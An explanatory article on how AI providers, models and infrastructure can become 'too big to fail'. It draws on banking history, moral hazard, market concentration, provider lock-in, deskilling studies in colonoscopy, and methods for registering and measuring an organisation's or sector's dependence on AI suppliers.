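# Avoiding "too big to fail" dynamics in deployed AI systems and infrastructure

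## What "too big to fail" means for AI

A company or system is "too big to fail" when so many others depend on it that a government would rescue it or keep it running rather than let it stop. The phrase comes from banking. In artificial intelligence, it applies to providers (companies that supply AI models or the computing they run on) and to particular systems that deployers (organisations that use AI) have built into their own work. The public may have to pay for a rescue even though it had no say in the risks. People who own, fund and use such a company also come to count on a rescue, which changes how they behave long before anything goes wrong.

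### From Continental Illinois to 2008

Continental Illinois was one of the largest banks in the United States when rumours of its failure set off a run in May 1984. It had grown fast on oil and gas loans, many of them bought from a reckless Oklahoma lender, and had funded them largely with money-market borrowing instead of household deposits. Within ten days, large depositors and other creditors withdrew about 30 percent of its funding. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American bank deposits, then guaranteed all of the bank's creditors and later took an 80 percent stake in its holding company. Regulators feared that the bank's failure would harm the rest of the banking system. Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois* counts at least 180 other banks with substantial exposures to it.

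At the congressional hearings that followed, Representative Stewart McKinney said, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." He probably did not coin the phrase, according to Marketplace (2023). The Cleveland Fed lists three earlier rescues with the same motive, starting with the Bank of the Commonwealth in 1972.

The 2008 financial crisis made the problem international. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed that September, governments put public money into failing banks and guaranteed their debts. In 2010, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defined the term in written testimony to the commission investigating the crisis. He said a too-big-to-fail firm is so large, complex and interconnected, and performs such critical functions, that its sudden liquidation would severely damage the financial system and the wider economy. Governments step in,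 he said, because a disorderly failure would cost far more than preventing one, not because they favour the firm's managers, owners or creditors.

Size is only one item on Bernanke's list. The IMF (2014) preferred the term "too important to fail", since a medium-sized bank can also cause serious damage if it has many connections or if nobody else can do what it does. The IMF also observed that the rescues had made the problem worse in one respect, because governments had encouraged strong banks to buy weak ones and many of the survivors ended up larger.

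### Implicit guarantees and moral hazard

Lenders charge a company less when they expect the government to rescue it, even if the government has promised nothing. This expectation is called an implicit guarantee. Suppose a lender can earn 4 percent a year without risk, and a company asks for a one-year loan. The lender thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the company will fail and repay nothing. To match the risk-free return on average, the lender must charge about 9.5 percent, because 0.95 × 1.095 is roughly 1.04. If the lender believes the government would repay the company's debts in four out of five failures, the chance of a loss drops to 1 percent, and the lender can charge about 5.1 percent. On $10 billion of borrowing, the lower rate saves the company about $440 million a year.

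Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else is expected to bear the loss. Suppose the company in the same loan example doubles its chance of failing to 10 percent. A lender with no hope of a rescue raises the rate by six points, to about 15.6 percent, which might well deter the managers from taking the risk. A lender who counts on the government raises it by only one point, to 6.1 percent, and has little reason to monitor the company.

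Real banks had smaller advantages than this invented company, but on enormous debts. The IMF estimated that in 2013 systemically important banks borrowed more cheaply by at least 15 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the United States and by 60 to 90 in the euro area. Studies that controlled for differences in risk between large and small banks still found sizeable subsidies, above all in 2008 and 2009, although some market participants argued that those differences explained the gap.

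In AI, how carefully a company guards against accidents matters as much as how much it borrows. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring the most capable AI models, points out that no government can credibly promise to withhold help from a critical sector or the victims of a disaster. Governments also tend not to charge for this protection, and the resulting moral hazard is called "charity hazard". The paper draws on a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's care depends on what it expects to put it out of business. A company may take more care than is efficient if it mainly fears ruin from accident claims, but it takes too little if it mainly fears ruin from poor profits. Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, but their model seems to imply fairly directly that an AI company that expects a rescue after a catastrophe will be much less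 afraid of ruin, and so less careful.

### Operational, financial and political routes

An AI company or system can become too damaging to stop because its users' work would stop too, because its financiers would fail with it, or because a government thinks the country cannot do without it. A company may be in only one of these positions, and the remedies differ.

The operational route to becoming "too big to fail" is systemic dependence, in which many organisations rely on the same provider, model or facility, so that one failure stops them all together. This can happen even if every organisation has been careful. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience, describes how a sector that builds many services on the same few outside models acquires a shared dependency that no single firm can see from its own position or fix with its own controls. The *International AI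 Safety Report* (2025) gives finance and health care as sectors where a fault in one widely used model could stop many organisations at once.

It is less clear how far the world has gone down this route. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that financial firms were adopting generative AI cautiously and that their use of it in critical functions appeared limited so far. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that most application developers keep a live backup with a second provider. If so, one provider's outage should not take down every application at once. The backup protects less if both providers rent the same data centre, or if everyone switches in the same hour and the second provider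 runs out of capacity.

On the financial route, the damage spreads through contracts and balance sheets, and the company's product may hardly matter. For example, an AI company commits to renting computing for years, a developer borrows against that contract to build a data centre, and a fund buys the loan. If the AI company fails, the rent stops, the developer cannot repay the loan and the fund takes a loss, even if all the company's users move to a rival within a week. Suppliers can deepen these financial ties by lending to their customers. *Chips too big to fail* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes how Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, lends to data-centre developers that then buy its chips. A slump in AI spending would therefore hit Nvidia's sales and its loans together.

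A company becomes too big to fail by the political route when officials decide that it is strategically indispensable, usually in a contest with another state. They can decide this before anyone has measured how much depends on the company, and can continue to believe it despite evidence against it.

In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship that the board feared could have compromised national security. The company lost $1.5 trillion in market value in less than two weeks, according to a Financial Times count cited by the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026). President Trump then publicly called for Huang's return, and the next day the board reinstated him, though it had previously ruled that out. Romm, Ember and Smith report in *Jensen Huang's return shows the lengths Trump will go to keep AI booming* that the shares rose more than 30 percent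 that day. When asked whether the stock market had influenced him, Trump said "Probably so", though he put more weight on the long term.

This rescue was unusual. Nvidia had lost its chief executive and much of its share price but was far from insolvent, and the government spent no public money. Nvidia's shareholders made a fortune and its chief executive returned, whereas Continental's shareholders lost their investment in 1984 and its managers lost their jobs. Trump himself held Nvidia shares, which gained up to $15 million in value, so the episode is hard to reconcile with Bernanke's description of officials acting without favour. It also provides little evidence about whether Washington would repay an AI company's creditors.

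The Nvidia case is better evidence that importance can reduce scrutiny. The attorney general dismissed calls to investigate Huang the day after his return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's Nvidia intervention raises questions about corporate impunity* (2026). The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang owes his Nvidia comeback to Trump* noted that federal inquiries were unfinished when the board accepted the government's assurances. The Securities and Exchange Commission had reportedly begun a separate investigation of Nvidia's accounts, so some scrutiny remained.

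### When the system that cannot stop is dangerous

Money can rescue a bank that is short of it, but it doesn't fix a dangerous flaw in an AI model, and the danger continues for as long as the flawed model stays in service.

Some time after a model's release, researchers might find that it may help attackers cause a disaster. If *p* is the probability of the disaster if the model keeps running, *H* is the harm, and *C* is the cost of switching the model off, then withdrawal is worthwhile when *p* × *H* exceeds *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. This assumes that withdrawal removes the danger, and it ignores any ordinary benefits of the model not counted in *C*. If the harm would be $100 billion and switching the model off shortly after release would cost users $1 billion, the threshold for withdrawal is a 1 percent chance of disaster. Two years later, hospitals, banks and ministries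 have arranged their work around the model, and the cost has reached $20 billion. Officials using the same rule now need to believe in a 20 percent chance, even though the model is just as dangerous as before.

The error in this example came before the decision, while *C* was growing and nobody was responsible for keeping it down. Nobody acts foolishly when the decision is made. The IMF similarly concedes that rescuing a bank is often the better choice once a crisis has arrived.

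*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) likewise treats "too big to fail" as a question of whether society keeps control of AI. It suggests obligations that rise with a company's systemic importance, modeled on the extra capital that international rules require of the most important banks. The argument about dangerous models rests on incentives, and it would be much stronger with a documented case of a provider keeping a dangerous model in service because of them. Providers can also often patch a model, filter its outputs or restrict who uses it, so the choice is not always between full service and none. But a partial fix becomes more tempting as withdrawal becomes more disruptive, whether or not the fix is adequate.

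### The five layers, and how each one fails

Gambacorta and Shreeti, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, divide the AI supply chain into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and applications. A failure looks different depending on which layer it starts in.

An interruption in chip supply would affect deployed AI systems gradually. If Nvidia, which has over 90 percent of the market according to Gambacorta and Shreeti, stopped shipping tomorrow, the chips already in data centres would keep working. Deployers would notice a shortage over the following months, as computing became more expensive and providers rationed access. A defect in the chips themselves, or in the software that programmers use to run them, could disrupt systems much faster.

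Cloud computing means renting machines in someone else's data centre. When that data centre fails, every service in it stops within minutes. Those services can include models from competing companies, so a deployer can lose several suppliers at once even though they looked like alternatives.

Problems with training data are the hardest to notice, because a finished model no longer needs the text and images it learned from. If a publisher withdraws its archive, or machine-written text pollutes the web, the current model works as before and only later models are affected. Errors planted in a popular dataset can enter several companies' models without any visible interruption.

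Foundation models are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. During an outage, applications built on them return error messages, and a fallback can take over, such as another model, simpler software or a human procedure. A faulty update is worse because applications would keep responding with wrong answers, and a fallback triggered only by outages would not start. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a flaw accidentally introduced by a leading provider could spread quickly to every application built on its models.

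Applications, the products people use, tend to fail one at a time, and most have rivals. The exceptions can be small, which makes them easy to overlook. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the "systemic risk" category. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that such a test may miss smaller systems deep inside critical infrastructure and catch huge models that society hardly relies on. A small program that dispatches ambulances, for example, could matter more than a famous chatbot.

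### Where the comparison with banks holds and where it breaks

*Systemically Important Technology*, an article in the Texas Law Review, proposes judging technology firms by the criteria regulators apply to financial firms, including size, interconnectedness, substitutability and leverage (the use of borrowed money). It cites Zoom as an example of a firm more important than its size would suggest. Zoom had about 4,400 employees at the start of 2021, when much of the world's schooling and office work relied on its video calls.

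Interconnection applies to AI much as it does to banks. Continental provided services to hundreds of smaller banks, and a model provider now supports hundreds of applications. The FSB notes that some global technology companies supply both the models and the infrastructure beneath them, which makes it easier for problems in one layer to spread to the next. Substitutability, meaning how quickly a user can replace a service and at what loss of quality, also applies. Other banks could not easily have taken on Continental's role overnight. Similarly, a hospital that has spent a year fitting its records system to one model may not be able to switch quickly to another.

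Banking also offers some evidence that regulation can reduce the problem. After 2008, governments required the largest banks to hold more capital to absorb losses, supervised them more closely, and wrote rules for winding them up. In 2021, the Financial Stability Board concluded that these reforms had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk without material side effects, though gaps remained.

But an AI provider has no depositors who can demand their cash at any moment. When a bank looks weak, each depositor has a reason to withdraw before the others, which is how Continental lost nearly a third of its funding in ten days. Shareholders who want to leave must find a buyer, and their selling takes no cash out of the company, so Nvidia's $1.5 trillion fall in market value did not reduce its cash. An AI company that spends more than it earns does depend on new money from investors and lenders,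 who can refuse to provide it. A company that loses this funding fails more slowly than a bank in a run, which probably gives a government months to prepare, while bank regulators may have only a weekend.

The other difference is that an AI model can outlast the company that owns it. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in files. If the owner goes bankrupt, another company could in principle load those files onto its own machines and keep serving the same users. It would need enough chips, engineers who know the system and the legal right to use it, none of which is certain. A failed bank leaves loans and buildings, but its customers relied on its ability to pay them on demand, and no one can copy that ability to another bank. So a government that wants to protect an AI service may not have to save the company that built it. But if the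 model itself is dangerous, the company's bankruptcy will not remove the danger.

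## How separate adoption decisions create shared dependence

Systemic dependence usually builds up without anyone choosing it, through decisions that can each make sense for the organisation making them. A hospital, a bank and a tax office each look for the AI provider that suits them best, and because few suppliers are both good and cheap, many organisations end up with the same one. Each then arranges its work around that provider until leaving would be expensive, and its staff may lose practice at the tasks they have handed over. The evidence that organisations cannot easily switch providers is considerably stronger for chips and cloud computing than for AI models.

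### Why a few suppliers serve most of the market

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, start from the fact that a foundation model costs a great deal to train and much less to run. The more customers share the training cost, the less each has to pay, so the largest provider can undercut the others. Suppose two companies each spend $2 billion training a model and 20 cents on every task it carries out. The first company's model does 10 billion tasks, at an average cost of 40 cents, and the second company's does 1 billion, at an average of $2.20. The first company can make a profit charging 50 cents, but the second cannot match that price without losing most of what it spent on training.

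Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. They also attributed this tendency to the advantage of entering early, the scarcity of skilled researchers, data and computing power, and the ability of a company that already has one model to build the next more cheaply than a newcomer can. They disputed a Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, which claimed that the market had no significant barriers to entry, but they agreed that competition would be intense for models behind the frontier.

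The cost argument has probably weakened since 2023. Newer reasoning models do far more computing for each answer, so running them accounts for more of the total cost. If each task in the example costs $2 to run instead of 20 cents, the larger company's average cost becomes $2.20 and the smaller company's becomes $4.00. The smaller company then spends less than twice as much per task as the larger one, instead of more than five times as much. Gambacorta and Shreeti mention DeepSeek, a Chinese model reportedly trained for much less than OpenAI's GPT-4. Even so, they found that only a handful of firms dominated a market of more than 300 foundation models.

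Data can reinforce a provider's lead. A provider with many users sees what they ask for and where the model goes wrong, and can use this to improve the model, which attracts more users. Gambacorta and Shreeti are cautious about how strong this feedback is, since it varies between applications and extra data may bring diminishing returns. They are more confident that companies with private data will gain an advantage as good public data runs short. Google and Meta, for example, can draw on what people write and post on their platforms.

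### Companies that own several layers

Vertical integration means that one company operates at several stages of a supply chain. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out cloud computing, develop or finance AI models, and sell applications built on them. According to Gambacorta and Shreeti, large technology companies supplied 33 percent of all the capital that AI firms raised in 2023, and 67 percent of what generative AI start-ups raised. They also report that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI required OpenAI to use Microsoft's cloud, and that Amazon's investment in Anthropic carried a similar condition. Companies can renegotiate such terms, so they don't reliably show who uses whose cloud today. But vertical integration has continued. According to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found in February 2026 that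 large American firms, including Nvidia and Apple, operate across all layers of the AI supply chain.

Gambacorta and Shreeti describe a "cloud-model-data loop", in which a company's cheap access to computing helps it train better models, whose users then supply data for the next ones. The integration of cloud and AI services also affects which models deployers choose. A hospital that already keeps its records in one company's cloud can often add that company's AI service under the existing contract, without vetting a new supplier or moving data. A rival's service would have to be much better to be worth the trouble. If most hospitals reason this way, concentration in cloud computing carries over into AI models, even when the cloud company's models are no better than the alternatives.

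Concentration may have one benefit for safety. Vipra and Korinek note that competition can push companies to release products quickly and spend less on safety research, so a company with few rivals might take more care. That benefit would shrink if the company expected to be rescued from failure.

The market shares below come from Gambacorta and Shreeti (July 2025) and describe the market at that time or somewhat earlier.

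| Layer | Largest suppliers | Share of the market |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia | Over 90 percent |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Nearly three-quarters together |
| Foundation models | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta | Dominant, with no percentage given |
| Chatbots, one kind of application | ChatGPT | 60 percent in 2024 |

The chip and cloud figures will probably stay accurate longer than the others, because data centres take years to build and customers find it hard to leave their providers. If the chip figure covers only sales, it excludes chips that cloud companies design for their own use, and Nvidia's share of all AI computing would be lower than the figure given. These shares measure how concentrated supply is, and a particular sector's dependence on those suppliers has to be measured separately.

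### How a deployer becomes tied to one provider

Imagine that a city's benefits office starts using a language model to sort incoming letters. In the first month, staff have only a few prompts (instructions to the model) and could switch providers in an afternoon. Over the next two years, they reword the prompts until this model handles them well, and they build their tests around the mistakes it tends to make. An equally capable model might still misread prompts written for the first one.

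The office then pays for fine-tuning, or further training of the model on the office's past letters. If it changes providers, it keeps the letters but usually not the fine-tuned model, so it would have to pay for the training again. Next, the office adopts agents, which are AI systems that carry out work in several steps by operating other software. It connects them to its case files and payment system using the provider's tools, and a new provider's tools would need new connections and new security checks. The office has also signed a three-year contract with a minimum spend in exchange for a discount. The provider's servers now hold the records of how the system handled past cases, which the office needs whenever someone appeals.

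Suppose a rival now offers the same service for $60,000 a year less. Switching in the first month would have cost perhaps $5,000, which the office would have recovered within about a month. After two years, switching costs $250,000 and takes more than four years to recover, and both products may be obsolete by then. It makes sense for the office to stay, so its provider can raise the price somewhat without losing the office as a customer.

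Losing a provider is harder to recover from when a whole sector depends on it than when one office does. If 300 offices have built on the same provider and it closes, they all need the same rebuilding work in the same month. A limited number of programmers can do that work, so an office that had planned on three months could wait much longer. An estimate of switching costs that assumes one office is moving under ordinary conditions will be too low when every office has to move at once.

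These ties differ between layers. Cloud customers pay egress fees to move their data out, and Gambacorta and Shreeti list these fees, proprietary software and bundled services among the barriers to switching. For chips, the main tie is CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, which does not work on rival products. It binds the companies that train and serve models more than it binds the benefits office, which may not know what chips it is using. Ties to a model can be very loose. If a program only sends text to a model and gets text back, developers can redirect it with a small code change, provided someone has tested the prompts on the other model. Consistent with this, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that most application developers keep a live backup with a second provider. Switching is harder for deployers whose agents and fine-tuned models depend on one provider.

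### Whether people lose the skill to take over

An organisation has no human fallback if its staff can no longer do the work well. The best-known evidence on this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The centres then switched the system on for some days and off for others as part of a randomised trial. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the system arrived with those in the three months after.

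Before the AI system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without AI, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. This drop of six percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the system's markings and were less focused without them.

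The drop has other possible explanations. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier ones. The researchers also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), a Stanford gastroenterologist, notes in a review of the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, that inspection time could affect detection considerably. The drop was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, so it could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

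The results with AI switched on also make the study harder to interpret. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of 734 patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI, although the difference could be due to chance. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If the Polish doctors had lost only their unaided skill, they would probably have done at least as well with AI as they had before. Something else, such as the heavier workload or a change in patients, may have lowered both rates, or the doctors may have become less careful even with the AI running. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the drop.

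*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only this one study. A larger trial has since suggested the opposite. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, which is a less well-validated measure than counting patients with laboratory-confirmed adenomas.

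The six experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3 percent of patients before using AI, 26.7 percent while using it and 27.2 percent after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 percent, but their gain from the first phase to the last disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. So AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it, and neither group showed a lasting loss of skill. The trial could have missed a modest loss, since it included few doctors and some did very few examinations in the last phase.

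Two other studies are also mildly reassuring. In a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, discussed in the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, doctors' unaided detection rates held up after AI arrived. Pedersen and colleagues point out that ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better, but studied only six doctors.

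The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, much as they would in a sudden outage. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, as they would after a planned withdrawal, and had time to readjust. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. The Polish study is more relevant to planning for outages, even though its evidence is weaker.

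Neither study covers what happens when people stop doing the task altogether. A doctor using these systems still performs the whole examination by hand and looks at the same screen. In the benefits office, the staff who used to sort letters may have changed jobs or left, and new employees may never have learned how. The office then lacks people as well as practice, which is likely to take longer to fix than a lapse in attention.

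Staff lose skills at the application layer, where people use the product. This loss makes an organisation depend on having some AI system, whichever company supplies it. It may not matter much if a second model can take over within minutes, but it matters a great deal if both models fail together, or if the organisation has to stop using AI because the models have become unsafe.

### How replaceable the leading models are

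The best evidence against a growing dependence on one provider is how quickly new models overtake the leading ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead from then to June 2026. These models held the lead for a median of about seven weeks, and none for more than 98 days.

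The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead among AI models changed hands 17 times, but the new leader often came from the same company as the old one. Two OpenAI models, o1-mini and o1, led consecutively for 194 days in total from September 2024. Five of the six longest leads in Epoch AI's data belong to OpenAI. Some changes in the lead also reflect score differences smaller than the margin of error. Deployers concerned about which company they depend on have therefore seen less turnover than the count of 17 suggests.

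The gap between first and second place is more useful for judging substitutability. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led with a score of 161.3, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 with 161.0. Google's best released model scored 155.1. A customer forced to leave OpenAI that month could have immediately found a model of about the same general ability. This is hard to reconcile with a natural monopoly. It is closer to the small number of leading producers that Vipra and Korinek had also considered possible.

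Two models with similar scores are not necessarily interchangeable in a particular job. The index averages many tests, and Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise their models for some of them. To switch models, the benefits office would still have to rewrite its prompts and rebuild its agents. The extra work may be a little less than it seems, because providers retire old models, so even a deployer that stays with one provider has to retest its prompts from time to time. Models from different companies may also make similar mistakes, so switching would restore the service but might not correct a fault.

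This evidence also applies only to models, and rival models may still share a data centre and a make of chip. Nvidia could keep its share of the chip market through all 17 changes in first place, since the competing companies would still be buying its chips. A deployer with contracts for two models has reduced its dependence on any one model, where alternatives were already plentiful, but may not have reduced its dependence on a single data centre or make of chip.

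### Whether large providers are more reliable

A large provider may also be safer than a system a small organisation runs itself. The provider can employ engineers around the clock and keep spare machines in several places, while a small hospital may have one server room and one person who understands it. This argument is strongest for cloud computing. It is weaker for models, because an organisation with enough machines can run an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. However, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The argument hardly applies to chips, because no hospital would make its own.

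Switching to a more reliable shared provider can make sense for each hospital and still leave the sector worse off. Suppose 200 hospitals each run their own system, which fails on five random days a year. If they all move to a provider that fails on only one day a year, lost hospital-days fall from 1,000 to 200 a year. But with separate systems, fewer than three hospitals are down on an average day, and more than ten are down together only about once in twenty years. With the shared provider, all 200 are down together one day a year.

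Which arrangement does more harm depends on how fast harm grows with the number of hospitals down at once. If it grows in proportion, the shared provider does a fifth as much harm. But if three hospitals stop, their neighbours can take in urgent patients, while if 200 stop, there may be nowhere to send them. If harm grows with the square of the number, the shared provider does roughly eleven times as much. These numbers are invented, and the real answer for any sector depends on how well its members can cover for each other. A hospital choosing a provider will mainly count its own lost days, which fall from five to one with the shared provider. It has little reason to count the patients it can no longer take in from its neighbours.

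## Measuring how dependent an organisation or sector is

To measure its dependence on AI, an organisation can list every use, work out how long each could stop before causing serious harm, trace the suppliers behind it, and estimate how quickly a substitute could take over. An authority can then combine many organisations' results to find the suppliers a whole sector relies on. Most of the evidence below comes from finance, where regulators know a good deal about which firms use AI but much less about what would happen if it stopped.

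### Listing every use

The register should have one line for each task that AI performs, since a single product may perform several tasks of very different importance. Each line should give the supplier, the person responsible, and whether the system only advises staff or acts by itself. The FSB suggests also recording the type of AI and its materiality, meaning how much the business depends on it.

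Organisations don't agree on what to count. The FSB found that when firms buy a model and modify it, some record it as the supplier's model and others as their own. A firm that records it as its own drops the supplier from its register, though it may still need that supplier for updates. According to the June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a member of the consortium, which the Bank co-chairs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), warned that firms also define an AI "use case" differently. One bank could count twelve use cases where another would count one for the same systems.

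AI inside ordinary software is easy to miss. A hospital might buy an appointment system that, after an update two years later, starts sending patients' messages to a language model. The hospital would have no record of an AI supplier because it never chose one. The FSB proposes measuring this indirect exposure by the share of all bought-in business applications that rely on AI. To calculate it, the hospital has to ask every software supplier, including those that don't advertise AI, and ask again after major updates. Many firms start with limited knowledge. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that in a 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it.

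Staff also use AI that their employer never bought. A caseworker who summarises files with a personal chatbot account leaves no trace in purchasing records. Network logs and expense claims will reveal some of this use, but not a chatbot on the caseworker's own phone. An organisation that punishes people for admitting such use will get a misleadingly short register. An anonymous questionnaire would probably work better, especially if it asks which work staff could not finish tomorrow without these tools.

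### Rating criticality by time

Criticality is how much harm a service's failure would cause and how soon. In finance, the FSB calls an AI service critical if its failure could significantly impair a firm's viability, critical operations or ability to meet key legal obligations. A hospital could use the same test with patient safety in place of viability.

For each line in the register, the organisation then estimates how long the service could be down before serious harm began. An estimate in hours or days is more useful than a label such as "high", because managers can compare it with the time needed to restore or replace the service. The estimate should assume that the outage comes at a bad time. For example, a tax office might manage without its AI system for two weeks in summer but for only a day in the last week of filing.

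The register also needs an estimate of how long errors could go undetected, because a faulty update can do harm without stopping the service. For example, a letter-sorting system that can safely be down for five days might misfile urgent letters for a month before anyone notices.

These ratings usually come from the people who run the systems, who may rate a system as unimportant to avoid extra controls or as vital to protect its budget. The ratings also go out of date. The FSB recommends reassessing criticality periodically, because a firm's reliance on a service and the available substitutes both change.

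### Tracing suppliers down to the data centre

An nth-party supplier is one that supplies an organisation's suppliers, directly or indirectly. An organisation traces the chain by asking each supplier whose model it uses, whose cloud that model runs on and in which data centre. The benefits office from the earlier example might end up with this register, whose entries are all invented.

| Task | Serious harm begins after | Chain of suppliers | Replacement ready in |
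|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting letters | 5 days | Model A, on Cloud X | 2 days, using staff |
| Flagging urgent hardship claims | 1 day | Case software, using Model A, on Cloud X | 3 weeks |
| Checking payments for fraud | 2 days | Model B, on Cloud X | 1 day, using older software |
| Drafting routine replies | 30 days | Model C, on Cloud Y | 1 hour |

Three of the office's four tasks stop if Cloud X fails, even though the office uses three models from three companies. Hardship claims are the most urgent problem, because the replacement would arrive 20 days after serious harm had begun. The replacement times are based on only one task failing. If Cloud X fails, the office needs staff for the letters and the hardship claims at once, and the older fraud software won't help if it also runs on Cloud X.

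Dependencies are harder to trace the further they are down the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board describes the AI supply chain as one of the most difficult areas to assess, partly because firms have limited ability to monitor AI companies. Many financial firms depend on chip makers only through the cloud services they rent. They also use open-source software libraries and pre-trained models without any formal contract, so a search of contracts won't reveal that use.

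A software company may decline to name its subcontractors, or replace one without telling customers. The office can require disclosure and advance notice in its contracts, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get them. Large firms struggle too. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February describe limited visibility of how models are designed, how their performance changes and when suppliers will update them. The consortium is working with an industry group to make the supply chain more transparent. Until the company answers, the office should enter "unknown" rather than leave the entry blank, which would make the company look independent. It should also assume that the missing supplier is one it already depends on.

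### Rating how easily each service can be replaced

For substitutability, the register already records how long a replacement would take, but the loss of quality is harder to judge because models with similar overall scores can differ in a particular job. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) sorts 452 public tests into 41 kinds of work activity and then into 38 areas of banking. The method compares models in pairs on each test and gives more weight to tests that still separate the best models, that many models have taken, and that recent models have taken. A bank can then compare likely replacements for a particular area of its business.

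This helps narrow the choice, but a specialised compliance test with few published results gets little weight, even if it closely resembles the work in question. Hudson acknowledges this limitation. A deployer still has to try the replacement on its own cases.

Getting permission to use a replacement model can take longer than the technical work. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, says that before testing a model on internal data, a bank must complete supplier and security checks, sign an agreement on data handling, and set up access controls. Many models are available only from companies with which the bank has no contract. If these approvals take six weeks, and rebuilding and testing take another four, the replacement time is ten weeks, even if an equally good model is already available. Completing the approvals in advance reduces it to four weeks.

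A deployer could go further and keep several approved models running, but the FSB warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage. The effort makes most sense for tasks where serious harm would begin before the replacement arrived, which in the benefits office means the hardship claims.

### Adding up a sector

A single organisation can't see how many others rely on its suppliers, so an authority has to collect the registers and combine them. The FSB's report suggests indicators for four criteria: criticality, concentration, substitutability and systemic relevance. The first three are as defined above, with concentration measured across a sector. Systemic relevance is whether one supplier's failure could affect many institutions or the wider financial system. These factors create systemic risk when they combine, as when many firms use the same critical service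 and cannot replace it, but not necessarily on their own.

The table lists the FSB's indicators for each criterion, with an explanation of what each one adds.

| Criterion | Indicator | Use to an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Registers of critical AI services and their providers | Identifies suppliers that many firms call critical |
| Criticality | Number of critical applications supplied by third parties | Gives the amount of essential work that relies on outsiders |
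| Criticality | AI services named in recovery and resolution plans | Picks out services a firm would need even while failing |
| Criticality | AI services on banks' maps of their interconnections | Links each service to the operations it supports |
| Concentration | Number of AI services, and of critical ones, from one provider or closely connected providers | Counts linked companies as one possible source of failure |
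| Concentration | Providers' market shares in models, hardware, infrastructure and data | Allows a comparison between layers |
| Concentration | Exposure to AI services in particular countries or regions | Reveals exposure to a local disaster or a foreign government's decision |
| Concentration | Supply-chain dependencies that firms find through their own checks | Reaches nth-party suppliers |
| Substitutability | Cost and performance of widely used services | Indicates whether a comparable service exists |
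| Substitutability | Estimated cost and time of switching | Indicates whether firms could move to it soon enough |
| Substitutability | Number of competitive providers in each market | Gives the number of places firms could go |
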